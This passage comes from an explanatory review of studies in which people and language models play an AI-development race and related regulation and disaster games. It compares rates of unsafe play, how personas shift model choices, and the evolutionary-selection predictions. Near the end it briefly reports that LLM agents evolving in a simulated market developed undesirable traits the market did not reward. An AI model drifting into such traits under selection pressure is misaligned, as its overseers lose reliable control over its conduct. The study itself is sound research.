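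The model's failure at 60 per cent risk is the easier one to excuse. By the payoffs above, Conditionally Safe begins to risk-dominate Conditional Unsafe at a maximum risk of about 0.63, so a slight change in the game would move the prediction from 98 per cent to nearly zero. The model would then correctly predict that the 60 and 90 per cent groups behave alike, but it would still be wrong about how often they played UNSAFE, which was more than half the time in both groups.

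To fit the data better, the experimenters allowed for more noise by raising the mutation rate to 5 per cent, then looked for the best-fitting selection strength. At that strength, selection is so weak that imitation is nearly random, and payoffs only shift the predicted share of UNSAFE play away from 50 per cent. The predicted share is well above 50 per cent when the risk is 10 per cent, slightly above it when the risk is 60 per cent and slightly below it when the risk is 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that the model captures the direction of the treatment effect, including less UNSAFE play at the highest risk.

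The model's fit is weak support for selection. The model was fitted to only three treatment results, and the experimenters chose the fourth strategy after seeing how people played. The observed averages for the two higher risks are also practically the same, so the model has only one treatment effect to explain, the difference between the 10 per cent group and the others. That difference may partly reflect who was recruited and when.

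The experiment also did not allow for selection, because each person played one race and never saw how players in other pairs had done, so nobody could copy a more successful strategy. The long-run prediction, however, is for a population that has been through many races. A fairer test would let people play many races against changing rivals and see what others had earned before choosing again. If UNSAFE play at 90 per cent risk then fell from 56 per cent toward 2 per cent, that would be good evidence for the evolutionary account. If it stayed near 56 per cent, that would cast doubt on the account even for the simple game it was built to explain.

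## Language models playing the same race

In August 2026, a month after publishing their experiment with people, Fernández Domingos and Han worked with Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues to test language models on the same game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, copies of one model run all the companies in a race. In each round, every copy is told the maximum risk, the positions and the previous moves, then chooses SAFE or UNSAFE without seeing its rivals' new choices. Ordinary software calculates progress, payoffs and setbacks. The researchers also ran races with three to five companies, using the payoff rule from the 2020 model's larger races.

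Pham and colleagues treat all their behavioural findings as exploratory until larger tests with a fixed plan replicate them. The main comparison has only ten races per model at each risk level.

### Can a model follow the game?

A model can return a valid move without keeping track of the race, and one mistaken move changes every later round. Pham and colleagues therefore first audited Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, by collecting 685 answers to questions about the game.

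| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a new move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could state the rules but could not reliably apply them over several rounds. Its overall accuracy rose from 52 to 76 per cent when the question included a verified calculation. Rewording the question mattered less, changing whether the answer was right in only 3 of 41 pairs of questions.

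Help with the arithmetic may also change how a model plays. In 60 further races, the researchers compared the normal prompt with one that added a card listing each move's immediate consequences. UNSAFE play was 52 per cent without the card and 61 per cent with it, but the margins of error overlap and the average payoff hardly changed.

The audit included none of the seven models that the researchers compared with people. A small 2024 model's errors are weak evidence about a much stronger model such as Claude Opus 5, but nobody has shown that the stronger models tracked the race correctly.

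A model that passes such an audit might still not use its correct answers when it plays. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a game where six players pay into a fund to avert a shared disaster. When asked whether paying or not paying would earn more, three of the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed. In the game itself, those three paid almost the same amount at low and high risk.

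Errors in researchers' own software can also mislead them. The corrected version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) states that the first release recorded default values as models' choices and reported a framing effect that did not exist. Pham and colleagues guard against recording defaults as choices by marking a whole race as contaminated if the software fails to read even one reply.

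### Similar averages, different play

Over the first five rounds, UNSAFE made up 17 per cent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33 per cent of Claude Opus 5's and 54 per cent of GPT-5.4-nano's. People chose it 56 per cent of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent. The next table shows how UNSAFE play over whole races varied with the maximum risk, alongside the evolutionary model's predictions under strong selection.

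| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models chose SAFE more often as the risk rose, which the experimenters had expected people to do. But even at 90 per cent risk, where mutual SAFE play earns almost nine times as much as mutual UNSAFE play, they chose UNSAFE far too often for their own payoffs.

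Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, although its average of 33 per cent UNSAFE play doesn't show this. It played UNSAFE almost always at 10 per cent risk and almost never at 90 per cent, so the average implies that it almost never did so at 60 per cent either. This is close to the best that a pair can do, since mutual UNSAFE play has a higher payoff than mutual SAFE play only at 10 per cent risk. Opus therefore departs from the evolutionary prediction at 60 per cent risk, the one level where UNSAFE play is predicted to spread even though it is bad for the pair. However, Opus played only against a copy of itself, which never took advantage of its restraint.

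GPT-5.4-nano has almost the same average as people but seems to play differently. Pham and colleagues ran the same machine-learning test on the models as on people. The rival's last move carried 7 per cent of the weight in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's choices, compared with 48 per cent for people. The gap between the companies carried the most weight for GPT-5.4-nano, at 33 per cent. These figures are weak evidence because both sets of predictions were barely better than guessing.

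The researchers sorted the sequences of moves in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, but 52 per cent of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them, compared with 13 per cent of sequences across all players.

Claude Sonnet 5 looks most like people in the prediction test, with 51 per cent of the weight on the rival's last move. This may not be reciprocity, because two copies of a model tend to make the same move in the same situation. Each copy's last move therefore helps to predict the other's next one, even if neither is responding to the other. Pham and colleagues reject a similar figure for Opus as evidence of reciprocity because the level of risk alone explains its choices.

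The title's claim that humans are more diverse is true of these data but not very surprising, because it compares 340 different people with 60 sequences of play from each model. A single person playing 60 times might look just as repetitive as a model, and the models differ a great deal from one another.

### The effect of labels and personas

In another test, the researchers replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q and presented the game through eight different stories, keeping the rules the same. Qwen2.5-7B played differently in six of the stories than in a neutral version when P meant SAFE, by up to 34 percentage points, but in none of them when Q meant SAFE.

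Swapping the meanings of the letters should not change how a player acts if it understands the game. But Qwen had failed the comprehension test for this version, getting only 12.5 per cent of state updates right, so the result shows how a model that does not understand the game responds to wording. The researchers also alternated the letter assignments between repetitions instead of testing both under identical conditions.

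When the race was presented as a story about technology, Qwen never played UNSAFE at any level of risk. At 90 per cent risk, this rate of zero is close to the evolutionary prediction of 2 per cent, but only because Qwen played the same way whatever the risk.

Personas had much larger effects. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive, in six versions ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious version to the most risk-taking one raised UNSAFE play in all seven models, by between 50.5 percentage points (GPT-5-nano) and 98.3 points (GPT-5.6 Terra). The increase for GPT-5.4-nano was 98.2 points, whereas raising the actual maximum risk from 10 to 90 per cent without a persona changed its play by about one point.

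People's own attitudes to risk had no such effect. On average, they played UNSAFE between 49 and 62 per cent of the time, whichever gamble they had chosen beforehand. The two results are not directly comparable, because the choice of gamble measures a person's attitude, while a persona is closer to an instruction. If a company let a model make such decisions, a sentence telling it the company's appetite for risk could influence its choices more than the actual risk.

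Stating the goal can also change how models play. In the game of Huynh and colleagues, four of the five models paid into the fund even when the probability of disaster was zero and paying could only cost them money. Three of those four paid far less when a neutrally worded prompt included the statement that only their own final payoff mattered.

### Three to five companies

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played the larger races, 180 in total, all without personas. In theory, more competitors should make UNSAFE play more attractive. GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily, but adding companies also changed the round payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the races do not isolate the effect of competition.

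The researchers also compared companies by their position before each move and added races with personas. The table gives GPT-5-nano's UNSAFE play after the first round.

| Persona | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Alone in last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Bold | 63% | 54% | 50% |

When the language models had no persona, companies that were behind took more risks, as the title of the human study would suggest, but with a moderate or bold persona, companies in the lead took more risks. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal happens because playing UNSAFE itself puts companies in the lead.

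Counting tied companies as leaders may explain the other half of the pattern. If every company plays SAFE, all of them are tied for the lead, so all their safe choices are counted as leaders' choices. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano mostly played SAFE, which would make its leaders look cautious even if position had no effect on them. Excluding races in which all companies were tied would be a simple check.

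Position made little difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano played UNSAFE. Without a persona, it did so between 84 and 87 per cent of the time in all three positions. A cautious persona cut the rate to 3 per cent or less, and a bold one raised it above 99 per cent.

### Language models in the regulation game

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game between users, developers and regulators. GPT-4o played all three roles in some games, and Mistral Large did in others. The researchers varied the cost of enforcement, the harm from unsafe AI and the bonus for catching unsafe developers. In half of the settings, users could adopt AI only if the regulator had a good reputation.

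The main finding is that the models were more "pessimistic" than the evolutionary theory predicts, meaning less trusting and less cooperative. The detailed results are more mixed. Without reputations, the theory usually predicts that users adopt unsafe AI while regulators do nothing. GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt it when playing a user, but enforced the rules more often than predicted when playing a regulator.

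In single-round games, GPT-4o responded to reputations by moving toward adoption, safe development and enforcement, while Mistral Large moved toward refusal, unsafe development and no enforcement. Both outcomes are equilibria when the cost of enforcement is low, so the models may have settled on different solutions to the same game. Their choices cannot show which one a population of real firms and regulators would reach.

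The two models behaved more alike over ten rounds than in a single round. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that, with either model, users' trust was mixed or fairly high without reputations, but users did not trust AI when their choice depended on the regulator's reputation. The trends from round to round still differed. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, whereas cooperation among Mistral's agents fell at first and later recovered. The researchers hypothesize that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes to regulation in their training data.

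Balabanova and colleagues ran the same two models in single-round games with media commentators added. As in the theory, commentators investigated when the reward for accuracy was high enough, and regulators did nothing when the media were already investigating developers. When the media investigated regulators instead, developers behaved less safely than the theory predicted.

The prompt may have confused the models. The researchers called the choices Option A and Option B to avoid loaded words. Their published example first describes a regulator who trusts developers, a developer who moves fast and a user who rejects AI, but the payoffs show that Option A means enforcing the rules, developing safely and adopting AI. A model that matched the first description to the first option would have chosen the opposite of what it intended. The models had to output only their choice, so there is no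 record of their reasoning.

### Adding selection

Like the experiment with people, the races between language models involve no selection, because no model receives information about what other pairs earned. Comparing the results with the predicted 98 per cent therefore can neither confirm nor refute the theory. The races can still test how a particular model responds to the payoffs that selection would act on.

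Huynh and colleagues took the missing step by putting different models in the same groups in their disaster game, measuring what each earned, and using those earnings in the usual imitation formula, with each model as a strategy. Six players had 40 units each and together needed to contribute 120 over ten rounds. If they fell short, they risked losing whatever they had kept.

Which model won depended on the population size. With six players, everyone was in the same group and faced the same disaster, so whoever paid least earned most. Imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to stop paying in the last round. At 90 per cent risk, groups under this selection reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if the researchers chose a model at random. With 30 players spread over many groups, players in successful groups could earn more than those in failed ones. At moderate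 and high risk, imitation then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its share.

This result weakens the hope that competition among a few laboratories will reward restraint. In a very small population, a strategy can spread by harming its rivals, even if it also harms itself. Removing one candidate could change the winner, so the ranking does not show how the models compare in general.

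Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's results also show that a model's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The model reliably contributed its fair share in the disaster game but played UNSAFE in 63 to 84 per cent of its moves in the race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of 15 models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, likewise found that both players cooperated in 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but 77 per cent of games where mutual defection was disastrous.

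Selection can also change the agents themselves. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 agents earned money by answering arithmetic questions. New agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt, and the population developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward.

Nobody has yet applied selection to language models in the race. The existing results don't include the payoffs this would require, because each model raced only against itself. A company that always plays SAFE does well against a copy of itself but earns little against one that always plays UNSAFE, and it is unknown whether Claude Opus 5 would stay safe against such a rival. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the study, so a new test would need to audit those models and then race them against one another.
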